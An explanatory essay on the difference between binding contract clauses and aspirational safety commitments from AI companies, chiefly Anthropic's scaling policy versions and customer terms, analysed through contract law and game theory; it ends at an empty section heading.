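# Binding safety clauses and aspirational safety roadmaps in AI vendor contracts and public commitments

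## Where AI companies make safety promises, and to whom

AI companies make promises about safety in policies on their websites, in lists of goals with dates, in pledges to governments and in contracts with customers. Some are binding commitments, in which the company takes on a stated duty, someone else can enforce it, and a breach has a consequence. Others are aspirational statements, in which the company says what it intends or hopes to do without taking on a duty to do it. Both kinds often cover the same subject and can appear on the same website.

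For example, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, must notify a customer in writing within 48 hours of becoming aware of a security breach that affects the customer's personal data. This requirement is in its *Data Processing Addendum* (2025), the part of its customer contract on personal data. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) sets a broader security goal for July 1, 2027. The company has a list of key improvements and writes that it "will aim to achieve a strong majority of them".

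If Anthropic breaks the first promise by telling a customer about a breach two weeks late, the customer has a claim for breach of contract. Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, the customer can give notice of a material breach and end the contract if Anthropic does not fix the problem within 30 days. It can also raise a dispute and, after 45 days without a settlement, take it to an arbitrator, whose award a court can enforce. The remedy is modest because damages cannot exceed the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months and exclude lost profits and other indirect losses.

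Suppose that by July 2027 Anthropic has completed only a third of its list. The customer would have no claim under the contract, though it could ask questions, complain in public or buy elsewhere. Anthropic has committed to reporting whether it achieves its goals, but it also decides how many improvements make "a strong majority", and it can change the roadmap before then. The two promises differ in who owes what to whom, what event makes the duty apply, when it is due, what evidence is required, who judges whether it was met, what happens if it wasn't, and who can change it.

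### What companies publish

Eight kinds of document carry most of these promises, and companies hold the pen for nearly all of them.

| Document | Who writes it | Who receives it | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier safety framework | The company | The public | The company |
| Safety roadmap | The company | The public, often with redactions | The company |
| Risk report | The company | The public, often with redactions | The company, usually in the next report |
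| System card | The company | The public | The company |
| Pledge to a government | Officials and companies | The government and the public | The signatories, any of whom can walk away |
| Framework required by law | The company, to the law's specification | Regulators and the public | The company, within the law |
| Master agreement | The vendor, sometimes after negotiation | The customer | The vendor on notice, or both parties by signature |
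| Usage policy | The vendor | The customer | The vendor |

A frontier safety framework is a company's policy for assessing and limiting severe risks from its most capable models. It typically pairs dangerous capabilities with safeguards. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), for example, one such capability is significantly helping people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons. The safeguards for it include automated filters on the model's use, access controls and bounties for outsiders who find a way past the filters.

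Anthropic calls this policy a "voluntary framework" and a "living document". Its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, propose changes. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that chooses some of the directors. Customers and regulators have no vote. Anthropic's policy updates page (2026) lists eight versions between September 2023 and May 2026, and version 3.4 followed in July. Five of the nine versions date from 2026, although several of those made only small clarifications.

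One of two companion documents Anthropic added in 2026 is a safety roadmap, a published list of safety goals with target dates. Anthropic sets the goals and judges whether it has met them, and its policy describes them as "not hard commitments". It publishes the roadmap partly because it wants public deadlines to push its departments into work that competes with commercial priorities. Full-time employees, the board and the trust see the full text, while the public sees a redacted version.

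In a risk report, a company periodically describes the risks its models pose and explains why it is proceeding. Anthropic has committed to publishing one every three to six months. A system card accompanies the release of a new model and covers the tests the company ran, their results and the safeguards in place. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary for the research organization GovAI, Williams and Freund consider the risk report more ambitious because the company must also assess the overall level of risk and give its reasons for continuing.

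Both documents are mainly statements of fact as of a certain date. Under its policy, Anthropic will either keep its practice in line with what a risk report describes or track and report noteworthy departures. Dropping a safeguard and disclosing that later would therefore be consistent with the wording, even though a reader could easily take the description of the safeguard as a promise to keep it. Anthropic adds that it should make a strong attempt to stop lasting changes from significantly raising the risk.

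When companies make a pledge to a government, they sign a list of practices that officials publish, and customers are not parties to it. The law firm Akin Gump describes an early set of pledges in *White House Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional AI Companies* (2023). Fifteen companies promised, among other things, to test products internally and externally before release, invest in cybersecurity, label AI-generated content and share information about risks. The signers included OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, as well as sellers of business software such as Adobe and Salesforce. A company that breaks such a pledge may lose some goodwill in Washington, but the pledge itself gives nobody a right to sue. President Trump called the most recent pledge, from September 2026, "morally binding", as Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed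 accord to 'self-police' AI development*.

Some laws now require a safety framework. Williams and Freund describe the voluntary frameworks as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. The company still drafts the document, but the law determines what it must cover, and a public authority can act on a violation. Anthropic handles these duties in a Frontier Compliance Framework, separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. A buyer can therefore find two documents with similar names from the same company, one voluntary and one required by law, and should check which one a salesperson is quoting.

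### What customers agree to

A master agreement is the general contract under which a vendor sells its service to businesses. The vendor drafts it, and most customers accept it by clicking a button or using the service. Anthropic can change its standard terms by posting an update. Changes take effect after 30 days, or immediately if a change in the law prompted them, and do not apply retroactively. Anthropic tells customers in its *Trust & Compliance Center* that it will email them about updates.

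Other parts of the same contract can be harder to change. Anthropic reserves the right to amend its data processing addendum only as far as changes in data protection law require. The version of Anthropic's terms that Carahsoft, a reseller, offers to US government customers is firmer still, because the applicable addendum is the one in effect on the day the order starts.

A usage policy sets the vendor's rules for what customers may do with its models. The master agreement makes the policy part of the contract by naming it, which is called incorporation by reference. Usage policies contain a good deal of safety language, but most of it binds the customer rather than the vendor. Under Anthropic's terms, the customer must follow the policy, answer reasonable requests for information about its use of the service, and defend Anthropic against third-party claims that arise from a violation. Anthropic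 may suspend a customer that it reasonably believes has broken the rules.

Under the May 2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement, customers likewise may not violate OpenAI's policies or bypass its safety mitigations, and OpenAI may suspend those that break the policies. The vendors' own duties under these contracts concern matters such as data and information security. A customer's promise not to misuse a model does not oblige the vendor to prevent misuse by others.

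The published framework is normally not part of the customer's contract. Anthropic's terms include an integration clause, a standard provision that identifies the documents making up the contract and excludes everything else. It lists the usage policy, the policy on supported countries, the service-specific terms, the data processing addendum, the pricing page and anything else the terms incorporate, but not the Responsible Scaling Policy or the roadmap. A customer that chose Anthropic because of its framework would struggle to treat the framework as a contract term, because the contract supersedes all other understandings about the services.

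The two parties could change this by signing an amendment that names the framework. Otherwise, the two documents are connected mainly by an internal review at Anthropic, in which the Responsible Scaling Officer checks major contracts for consistency with the policy.

### The main dates

The White House obtained its pledges from seven companies in July 2023 and from eight more that September. Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023, and Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have since adopted similar ones. In Seoul in May 2024, many companies agreed to write their own frameworks. A LessWrong contributor discussing *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy* links that agreement to Anthropic's example. The state laws and the EU's code of practice, which details the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models, followed in 2025 and 2026. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026)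 announced a rewrite of its framework, which no longer implied that the company would pause development if it could not keep risks acceptably low. On September 29, 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, 2026).

### Legal force and verifiability

Legal force and external verifiability are separate properties of a promise, though people often confuse them. A promise has legal force if someone other than its maker can get a court, an arbitrator or a regulator to impose a consequence for breaking it. It is externally verifiable if someone the company does not control can obtain enough evidence to tell whether the company kept it. A precise promise with a date looks binding but may have no legal force. A customer may find it nearly impossible to check whether a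 company is complying with a flat contractual prohibition, even if the prohibition is binding.

Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, follows the political scientist Mark Bovens in dividing accountability into three conditions. Others must be able to observe the conduct, a competent body must be able to demand a justification for it, and that body must be able to impose consequences. Verifiability belongs to the first condition and legal force largely to the third, so an arrangement can meet one and fail the other. Rost compared six arrangements for governing AI, including US medical-device regulation and sentencing software in state courts, and rated the voluntary commitments of AI laboratories weakest in institutional design. Rost acknowledges that the ratings are one analyst's judgment.

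A buyer can give a safety promise legal force by getting it into the contract, and can make it verifiable by securing the right to see evidence that the company is keeping it.

Some contract terms have both properties from the start. Under its May 2025 agreement, OpenAI must give a customer its most recent independent security audit reports on written request, up to once a year. A customer that asks and receives nothing knows that OpenAI has not complied and can pursue the matter under the contract. Anthropic's 48-hour notice nearly meets this standard. The customer can see when the notice arrived, but it needs Anthropic's records to learn when Anthropic became aware of the breach.

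Anthropic's promise not to train models on customer content is legally binding but hard to verify. The wording is very firm: Anthropic "may not train models on Customer Content from Services". But customers see only the service's outputs, which seldom reveal what a later model was trained on. The data processing addendum lets customers audit compliance with its own terms, at their own expense and normally no more than once in 12 months. However, it mainly covers personal data, and the two sides must first agree on the audit's scope. In practice, most customers rely on the vendor's word and on the prospect of damages if a breach is discovered.

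In its roadmap, Anthropic set a deadline of December 15, 2026 to publish a policy proposal on embedded third-party evaluators, who are independent experts with deeper access to a company's models and internal information than outside testers usually get. Anyone can check whether Anthropic publishes the proposal by then, but customers have no claim against the company if it doesn't.

A safety promise can also be one that customers can neither enforce nor check. In August 2026 the White House was working with AI companies on a framework for vetting frontier models before release. Forlini (2026) reported in *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that participation would be voluntary and that only the companies that might take part would know the details. A company could tell its customers that it follows this framework, but they would have no way to enforce that statement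 and no published text to check it against.

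## What makes a promise binding

US courts enforce only some promises. The main test is whether the person who made the promise bargained for something in return, which lawyers call consideration. Open Casebook's *Enforceability* gives the example of someone who says "I will give you my car." That person has promised a gift and can normally back out, but "I will give you my car for $10,000" proposes a bargain that a court will enforce once the other person accepts. In *Collaborative Teaching Materials for Contracts*, Verkerke cites the legal scholar Stanley Henderson for one explanation of why courts treat gifts differently, which is that people may promise them without the care that an exchange encourages.

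A company that publishes a safety framework asks its readers for nothing in return, so the framework resembles a promise to make a gift. A customer contract is an exchange because the customer pays. But a safety clause in that contract can oblige the vendor to do very little, depending on the clause's type and wording.

### Contract terms and their wording

A covenant is a promise to do or not do something, such as a vendor's promise to report security breaches. A representation is a statement of fact that one party makes to persuade the other to sign, for example that the vendor has had no breach in the past year. If the statement was false, the customer may be able to cancel the contract or claim damages, but the vendor has promised nothing about next year. A warranty is a promise that a stated fact is true, or will remain true for some period. The customer can claim for breach of warranty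 even if the vendor honestly believed what it said.

A condition is an event that must happen before a party's duty applies. Suppose a customer owes a renewal fee only after it receives the vendor's latest audit report. If no report arrives, the customer can withhold the fee, but it cannot claim damages for the missing report unless the vendor also promised to supply one.

Much of what AI companies publish about safety, including system cards, is closest to a representation, so a buyer who wants the company to repeat a system card's tests on the next model needs a covenant.

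The verb is the first clue to whether a sentence creates a duty. "Shall" normally creates one, "may" gives permission, and "aims to" describes an intention. "Will" can either create a duty or describe an intention, as workers at Wal-Mart's foreign suppliers found in *Doe v. Wal-Mart Stores* (2009), a federal appeals court decision available on FindLaw. Wal-Mart's supply contracts included a code of conduct on pay, hours and child labor, under which Wal-Mart "will undertake affirmative measures", such as factory inspections, to monitor its suppliers. The workers argued that this was a promise to monitor.

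The court disagreed and held that Wal-Mart had only reserved a right to inspect. The sentence appeared under the heading "Right of Inspection". A supplier that violated the code could lose its orders, while Wal-Mart faced no consequence if it never inspected. The drafting specialist Adams, in *Wal-Mart Case Raises Issue of Categories of Contract Language*, thought the result sensible but would have written "may" instead of "will". A buyer who finds "will" in a vendor's document should therefore check whether the vendor faces any consequence for not doing what the sentence describes.

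A "reasonable efforts" clause creates a duty, but a court or arbitrator has to work out later what the duty required. Scott and Triantis (2006), in *Anticipating Litigation in Contract Design*, compare a contract for a widget weighing ten pounds with one for a widget of "merchantable quality". For the first, the court only has to establish the weight, but for the second it must also decide which facts count as evidence of quality. Likewise, a company accused of failing to take reasonable care would first propose what reasonable care consists of and then try to prove that it took those steps.

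Some economists have a low opinion of such clauses. Scott and Triantis cite a suggestion by Alan Schwartz that courts would accept any effort above zero, because courts cannot observe how hard someone tried. Scott and Triantis are more favorable, arguing that vague terms save the parties from negotiating over events that may never happen and let a court use hindsight. That could be valuable for AI safety testing, where a list of tests written in 2026 might be out of date a year later. The vendor still has an advantage in any dispute, since it holds most of the records and knows the most about what it could have done.

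Vagueness can also be a tactic. Thomas (2023), in *Decision Tree for Choosing Between Vague and Precise Contract Language*, tells drafters to first consider whether a vague term would give them a material strategic advantage and, if so, to use one. The next step also favors vagueness if a precise term would reveal confidential information or send a bad signal. A buyer reading a vendor's standard terms usually can't tell whether the vendor was saving on drafting costs or protecting itself.

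### Promises that the company can change

A promise is illusory, and creates no obligation, if the person making it is completely free not to perform. "We will test every model before release unless we decide otherwise" is an example. *Sec 43 Offers And Agreements Where The Promisor Retains An Option*, a legal treatise excerpt on Chest of Books, limits this rule to cases where the option is unlimited. A vendor that promises either an audit report or a meeting with its security team has made a real promise, although damages would depend on whichever is worth less to the customer.

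A vendor's right to amend its own terms can also make its promises illusory. Limits such as Anthropic's 30-day notice period and its exclusion of retroactive changes probably prevent this, though courts differ on how much notice is enough. Even with these limits, the customer should not count on such a promise for much longer than the notice period.

Incorporation by reference can bring an outside document into a contract, but it does not turn the document's aims into duties. If a vendor's framework consists mostly of things it "aims to" do, incorporating it adds mostly aims to the contract. Any duties in the document may also fall on the other party. Wal-Mart's code became part of its supply contracts this way, but its duties fell on the suppliers and not on Wal-Mart, much as an AI vendor's usage policy mainly binds its customers. The parties also need to specify a version, because if the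 contract incorporates a policy "as updated from time to time", the vendor can change the contract by editing the policy online.

### Remedies and who can claim them

The usual remedy for breach of contract is money, meant to put the customer where it would have been if the vendor had kept its promise. The loss from a broken safety promise is often hard to prove. A customer that learned of an incident two weeks late may have suffered no harm it can put a figure on. The parties can instead agree in advance on a sum for each breach, called liquidated damages. Scott and Triantis suggest that parties may do this when they know more at signing about the likely loss than a court could learn later. US courts generally will not enforce a sum so large that it amounts to a penalty.

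A customer may also be able to end the contract, recover prepaid fees or, less often, get a court order requiring the vendor to perform. FlaBizLaw's *Contract Principles for Business Litigation* warns that ambiguous drafting can undermine equitable remedies, which include such orders. For example, a judge would have trouble ordering a vendor to be more transparent, but can order it to hand over an audit report.

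Members of the public usually have none of these remedies. Someone outside a contract can enforce it only as an intended beneficiary, meaning roughly that the parties intended to give that person a right to performance. The Wal-Mart workers failed this test, even though the court assumed for the appeal that their factual allegations were true. They alleged that only 8 percent of audits in 2004 were unannounced, that workers were coached on what to tell auditors and that inspectors were pressured to write favorable reports. The court also rejected their negligence claims because Wal-Mart's voluntary inspections did not create a duty to protect the workers.

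Promissory estoppel is an exception for people who reasonably relied on a promise and were harmed as a result. Metzger and Phillips describe as controversial and relatively rare the cases that use it to protect reliance on indefinite promises. A person harmed by an AI system would have to show that the company's framework contained a definite enough promise and that they had relied on it. Most people who have never read the framework could not show reliance. A regulator may be able to act against a misleading safety statement even without a contract, but some statements are puffery, meaning they are too vague for a court to treat as fact.

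### Obligation, precision and delegation

Political scientists have studied similar problems in agreements between governments, which often have no court above them. *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) measures such agreements on three dimensions. Obligation is the extent to which a rule legally binds the parties. Precision is how clearly the rule defines what they must do. Delegation is how much authority they have given third parties to interpret the rule, apply it and settle disputes.

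Promises can vary independently in how binding they are, how precise they are, and how much authority they give third parties. The 1987 Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer was binding and precise but gave third parties little authority. The 1975 Helsinki Final Act on European security was moderately precise and explicitly not binding. The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, is binding but imprecise. It works because courts have spent more than a century deciding what a "restraint of trade" is.

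How much a vague rule constrains anyone therefore depends largely on delegation. Abbott and colleagues point out that when no court or agency has authority over an imprecise rule, the parties it is supposed to govern usually interpret it themselves. If the parties to a customer contract disagree about what "reasonable efforts" means, an arbitrator eventually decides, whereas under a voluntary safety framework the company decides whether its own efforts were reasonable.

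Escape clauses also differ in who decides whether they apply. Under the European Convention on Human Rights, governments may restrict certain rights in an emergency, but a court reviews whether the emergency justified the restriction. Under most arms control treaties, a country may withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardized its supreme interests, and no one else has to agree. The strength of a company's promise to pause unless a competitor is about to overtake it would depend heavily on who decides how close the competitor is.

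Precision does not always make a rule stricter. Abbott and colleagues note that drivers who normally go 50 miles per hour might slow down more for a sign reading "drive slowly" than for a 55-mile-per-hour limit. A company can likewise set an exact safety goal that it would have met anyway. The three dimensions measure how law-like a promise is, not how demanding it is or whether anyone complies with it.

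### When a promise is worth believing

Economists call communication cheap talk when it is "costless, nonbinding, nonverifiable" (Farrell, 1987, *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry*). It can still be informative. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) gives the example of an employer choosing between a demanding and an undemanding job for a new employee, Sally, who knows her own ability. If Sally would be miserable in the wrong job, she has no reason to lie and the employer can believe her. If she would want the demanding job whatever her ability, because it pays better, she will claim high ability either way and the employer learns nothing from her claim.

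A vendor's statement that it takes safety seriously is weak evidence that it does, since careful and careless vendors both gain from making it. A warning that a model is unsuitable for calculating drug doses is more believable, because it costs the vendor sales. Farrell and Rabin also describe intermediate cases, where the speaker wants to exaggerate only a little and rough statements can be credible even though exact ones are not.

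A company that wants customers to believe its promises has to give something up. Schelling (1956) observed in *An Essay on Bargaining* that "the right to be sued is the power to make a promise". Few people would lend money to a company or sign a contract with it if they could not sue it, even though being open to a lawsuit looks like a disadvantage to the company once there is a dispute.

Schelling also showed how a commitment can fail. He imagined a buyer who would pay $20,000 for a house but bets a third party $5,000 that he will not pay more than $16,000. The bet makes his low offer believable, unless the seller can find the third party and pay a modest sum to have the bet called off. A commitment's strength therefore depends on who can release the person making it. If a company can revise its policy whenever it likes, very little besides its reputation holds it to that policy.

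Reputation can be enough to make a promise binding, but only if outsiders can see both the promise and the result. In 1950 the US agency running the Marshall Plan announced that it would give more aid to countries with sound policies and less to others. Schelling thought the plan implausible because the agency had not set the base amounts, so nobody could have checked afterwards whether it had raised or lowered anyone's aid. He suggested tying a bargain over performance that others can't observe to something they can observe, as when an employer pays a salesman commission on sales instead of paying for effort. A vendor could similarly promise to publish test results by a certain date, which is easier to check than a promise to test thoroughly.

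Even parties that want a firm agreement will leave things out. *Incomplete Contracts and Control* (Hart, 2017) gives the example of a power company that builds a plant next to a coal mine and signs a long contract for pure coal. Ten years later, ash turns out to be the impurity that matters, and the contract does not mention ash. The mine's owner can demand a high price for cleaner coal, because an asset's owner decides how to use it when the contract does not specify. An AI customer is in a similar position when a new kind of risk appears that its contract does not cover. The vendor controls the model, so by default it decides what to do about the risk.

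Parties also leave out of contracts events they can easily foresee, including breach itself. If a vendor proposes a low penalty for breaking its promise, the customer may suspect that the vendor expects to break it. Halonen-Akatwijuka and Hart (2023) give another explanation in *More is Less*. When a contract fixes the outcomes for some events and a different event occurs, each side may treat whichever of those outcomes suits it best as the fair starting point for renegotiation. The resulting resentment can outweigh the benefit of the extra clause. Their argument is a theoretical model, and it works best for parties who already agree about what is fair. It is a weaker reason to omit notification duties, because the customer needs to act within hours and has little time to renegotiate.

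### Whether it pays to keep a promise

Schelling argued that many agreements hold only because future dealings are worth more than the immediate gain from cheating. Adding the chance of getting caught gives a simple condition. A company that cares only about money, and is neutral about risk, will keep a promise if

*p* × *L* > *G*

where *p* is the probability that someone detects and establishes the breach, *L* is the company's total loss if that happens, and *G* is what it gains by breaking the promise. The loss includes fines, damages, lost sales and harm to its reputation.

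Suppose a vendor has promised to have outsiders test each model before release. Skipping the tests once would save it $4 million in costs and delay. The fine is $1 million, and if customers found out, they would cancel business worth $20 million in profit.

| Situation | *p* | *L* | *p* × *L* | *G* | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine only | 25% | $1 million | $0.25 million | $4 million | Break the promise |
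| Fine and lost sales | 25% | $21 million | $5.25 million | $4 million | Keep it |
| Fine and lost sales, but little chance of detection | 10% | $21 million | $2.1 million | $4 million | Break the promise |

The fine would not deter this vendor even if detection were certain, because it is smaller than the gain. With a 25 percent chance of detection, a fine would have to exceed $16 million to deter the vendor on its own. Contract damages may not add much either. If a customer pays $200,000 a year and the contract caps damages at one year's fees, that customer's claim adds at most $200,000 to the vendor's loss. Most of the deterrence comes from lost sales, which depend on customers finding out and being able to switch vendors.

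With lost sales included, the vendor does better by keeping its promise if the chance of detection is above about 19 percent. An audit right that raised the chance from 10 to 25 percent would therefore lead the vendor to keep its promise, even if the fine stayed the same. Vague wording weakens this incentive, because a customer might learn exactly what happened and still be unable to prove a breach.

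Real companies are not this calculating. Staff may keep a promise because they think it right, or break it by mistake. Farrell and Rabin acknowledge that people seem to lie less than game theory predicts. But a buyer choosing a vendor for several years cannot be sure the same people will stay in charge, and the calculation shows which promises depend most on those people's goodwill.

### The eight questions

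These ideas lead to eight questions that a reader can ask about any safety promise. Four come from contract law: who owes what, to whom, what the consequence is for breach, and who can change the promise. Precision adds the questions of what triggers the obligation and when it is due, and delegation adds the question of who judges whether the promise was kept. The last question, what evidence would show a breach, comes from Schelling's problem of performance that nobody can observe.

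Here are three invented versions of a promise to tell customers about safety incidents. The first appears on a company's website: "We aim to be transparent about significant safety incidents." The second is a contract term: "Vendor shall use reasonable efforts to notify Customer promptly of material safety incidents." The third, also a contract term, requires the vendor to give written notice within 72 hours of first recording any event on an agreed list of incidents. The vendor must also keep an incident log that an independent auditor can inspect, and the contract sets out what the customer gets if a notice is late.

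| Question | Aspiration | Vague duty | Enforceable duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owes what? | The company states an aim and owes nothing | The vendor owes reasonable efforts to notify | The vendor owes written notice with agreed contents |
| To whom? | No one in particular | The customer | The customer, through a named contact |
| On what trigger? | An incident the company considers significant | A "material" incident, which the contract leaves undefined | The vendor's first record of an event on the agreed list |
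| By when? | No deadline | "Promptly" | 72 hours after that record |
| Shown by what evidence? | Whatever the company publishes | Mostly the vendor's internal records, which the customer may see only in a dispute | The date of the notice and the incident log |
| Judged by whom? | The company | An arbitrator, who must first decide what the words required | An auditor checks the dates and an arbitrator settles disputes |
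| With what consequence? | Possible criticism | Damages for any loss the customer can prove | A credit of 5% of the monthly fee, and a right to leave with a refund after a second late notice |
| Changeable by whom? | The company, at any time | The vendor, on 30 days' notice | Both parties, in writing |

The vague duty is worth having because a vendor that knew of a serious incident and said nothing for six months would probably lose in arbitration. The duty is least useful in closer cases, such as a ten-day delay in reporting an incident whose seriousness the vendor disputes.

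The enforceable duty also has a weakness. The 72 hours begin when the vendor records the incident, so a vendor could delay the deadline by recording it late. The parties could reduce this problem by starting the 72 hours at the earliest of several events, including an automated alert or a report from an outside researcher.

### The case for non-binding goals

Some safety goals may be better left unenforceable. Abbott and Snidal (2000) found in *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* that governments, firms and activists often prefer softer commitments, with weaker obligations, less precision or less outside authority. A company that could owe damages for missing a goal has a reason to promise only what it is sure it can do. Without that risk, it can publish a goal it has perhaps an even chance of reaching. It can also revise the goal quickly if research shows that the planned safeguard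 doesn't work, while amending thousands of customer contracts would take much longer.

Non-binding goals can also direct a company's own staff, which is one of Anthropic's stated reasons for having a public roadmap. *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) showed that a second audience can make a speaker more truthful. Employees can be that audience, since if a company exaggerates its plans to impress customers, its engineers may treat the exaggerated plans as instructions.

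Soft commitments sometimes become harder over time. Governments adopted a binding but very general convention on the ozone layer in 1985, and two years later they added the precise rules of the Montreal Protocol. Abbott and colleagues also mention areas where commitments stayed as they were or weakened, and they do not claim to know which pattern is more common.

A more specific objection is that a costly promise can discourage a company from finding the result that triggers it. Suppose a company promises to stop selling a model if its own tests show that the model could help an amateur make a biological weapon, and stopping would cost $50 million a month. The company could avoid that loss by reporting that the tests were inconclusive. It might run fewer tests or keep raising the standard of proof, and an outsider would struggle to show that it had broken its promise. Anthropic has made a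 version of this argument about its own framework. If the company promised only to publish the results and explain its decision, it would have less reason to avoid the finding, but it could also keep selling the model.

Schelling saw a related problem with threats. If the limit that triggers a punishment is not objectively defined, both sides may prefer to agree that nobody has crossed it. He recommended attaching consequences to visible acts, even somewhat arbitrary ones, and dividing a large penalty into small steps. For an AI company, the trigger could be the release of a model or the amount of computing power used to train it, and the first step could be an outside review instead of a complete halt. The company could also let an independent evaluator decide whether a model has crossed the threshold. The objection is therefore strongest against promises where the company both measures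 the trigger and would suffer the consequences of declaring that it has been met.

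## What the wording of company safety frameworks commits them to

Before its February 2026 rewrite, Anthropic's framework contained a promise of this kind. The company tested its own models and had to stop training or releasing them if they became dangerous before it had suitable safeguards. As of December 2, the current version is 3.4, from July 2026.

### The promise to pause

In version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risk acceptable. A model that reached a threshold for dangerous capabilities needed a matching set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL). Every model had to meet ASL-2. ASL-3 added protection against persistent misuse and against theft of the model by criminals and other non-state attackers.

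Anthropic had to show that a model was well below a threshold, and if it could not, it had to act as though the model had crossed it. If a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that were not ready, Anthropic could use faster substitutes that gave the same assurance. Failing that, it would withdraw the model from use or, if the problem was security, delete it. It would also pause training of any equally capable model until the ASL-3 security measures were in place.

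These sentences stated real duties, but narrower ones than the opening line suggested. The explicit duty to pause training concerned only ASL-3 security, and Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, the month version 2.2 took effect. It had not yet written the standards for more dangerous models. It promised to do so before training or deploying any model that needed them, so for those models a reader had to infer the duty to pause from the general commitment. Anthropic wrote in an early post, quoted in the LessWrong discussion *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit*, that the safety levels "implicitly" required it to pause training if its safety work fell behind.

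Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether a model was below a threshold and whether the safeguards were good enough. They had to tell the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before going ahead, but did not need their approval. If the policy was unintentionally ambiguous, the company would follow the judgment of either officer.

In a footnote, Anthropic said it "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall level of risk and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate. According to Williams and Freund, the 2023 version had a narrower exception for an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor moving so recklessly that a global catastrophe was likely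 and imminent. As with withdrawal from an arms control treaty, nobody outside the company had to agree that the conditions applied.

Press accounts made Anthropic's old policy sound stricter than it was. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* described a "binary trigger", under which Anthropic would stop training at a threshold unless it could be certain the AI would be safe. The policy's text required only that risk be "acceptable", and it allowed substitutes for missing safeguards.

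### A requirement narrowed in a footnote

Version 2.2 also shows how a company can relax a requirement without renaming it. ASL-3 security was supposed to make Anthropic highly protected against most attackers who might steal a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anthropic kept "internal employees" among the attackers covered but changed the footnote to that term.

The requirement had previously explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", roughly meaning skilled employees controlled by a foreign government. The new footnote excluded all state-compromised insiders and all sophisticated ones. It defined a sophisticated insider as anyone who had standing access to systems that process model weights or could request temporary access. The requirement therefore no longer covered the employees best placed to steal a model.

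Anthropic explained in its changelog that the main danger at this level was large numbers of people getting weapons advice from an unguarded model, which they were more likely to do by tricking the model than by stealing it. It added that only a relatively small number of employees might be able to steal it at all. That judgment about risk may be sound, but Anthropic made the change on May 14, 2025, and announced later that month that it was applying ASL-3. A customer who read about ASL-3 security in April and again in June would have found different requirements under the same name.

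Anthropic called this a minor revision and published a marked-up copy of the policy. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August also has a section on policy changes since the previous report.

### Duties, expectations and hopes

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic expects to carry out its own plans whatever competitors do, but it writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally" about the recommendations. Versions 3.1 to 3.4 keep this structure.

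The split moved one of the most expensive safeguards out of Anthropic's own promises. Version 2.2 required, at minimum, security against theft by states for a model that dramatically accelerated AI progress. Anthropic now includes security of roughly that strength only in its recommendations for the industry. It kept its existing safeguards and promises to maintain or improve them.

The table sorts sentences from version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) by what they oblige the company to do. "LTBT" stands for the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

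| Wording | Kind | When it applies | Who decides whether it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| "We will publish a Risk Report every 3-6 months" | Duty | On a schedule | Nobody needs to; the dates are public |
| "we will maintain equally or more robust measures over time" | Duty | Once a model can help people with basic training make chemical or biological weapons | Anthropic |
| "explicit approval of the Risk Report by the Board and LTBT" | Duty | When the case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that other developers pose anyway | Anthropic |
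| "We will delay AI development and deployment as needed" | Conditional duty | When Anthropic is clearly ahead with a highly capable model | Anthropic |
| "We expect to continuously meet the criteria in the right column" | Expectation | At the same weapons threshold, for the industry recommendations | Anthropic |
| "We broadly expect to lead the industry" | Expectation | Once AI can automate or dramatically accelerate AI research | Anthropic |
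| "we would strongly consider pausing development and/or deployment" | Hope or intention | In situations the conditional duties do not cover | Anthropic |
| "We will strive to advance these recommendations" | Hope or intention | At all times | No trigger |

The word "will" appears in both the first and last rows, but outsiders could prove that Anthropic had broken only the first promise. If seven months pass without a risk report, Anthropic has missed its deadline, but a failure to strive would be hard to show. The promise to maintain "equally or more robust" safeguards falls between these two because it states a duty, but outsiders would need a measure of robustness and access to the safeguards to check it.

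The firmest duties concern reporting and procedure. Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that a model it uses only internally could pose risks from misalignment or automated research well beyond those it has already analyzed publicly. Whenever it redacts part of a public risk report, it must disclose that it has done so. It may not use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns. About once a year, it must commission an outside review of whether it followed its main procedures, but not of whether its decisions were good.

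Anthropic has changed these duties too. Version 3.3 required it to share unredacted risk reports with all staff who have regular clearance. Since July, it has had to share the unredacted reports with at least 200 employees, while the rest of the staff with regular clearance see a lightly redacted version. Anthropic cited its growth and the sensitivity of some of the information.

Most of the eight questions have the same answers for versions 2.2 and 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. In both, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer judge whether a trigger applies. If Anthropic breaks a promise, both versions provide for internal investigation and correction but give outsiders no remedy, so neither is binding. The rewrite mainly changed what Anthropic says it will do and when.

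### Commitments that depend on competitors

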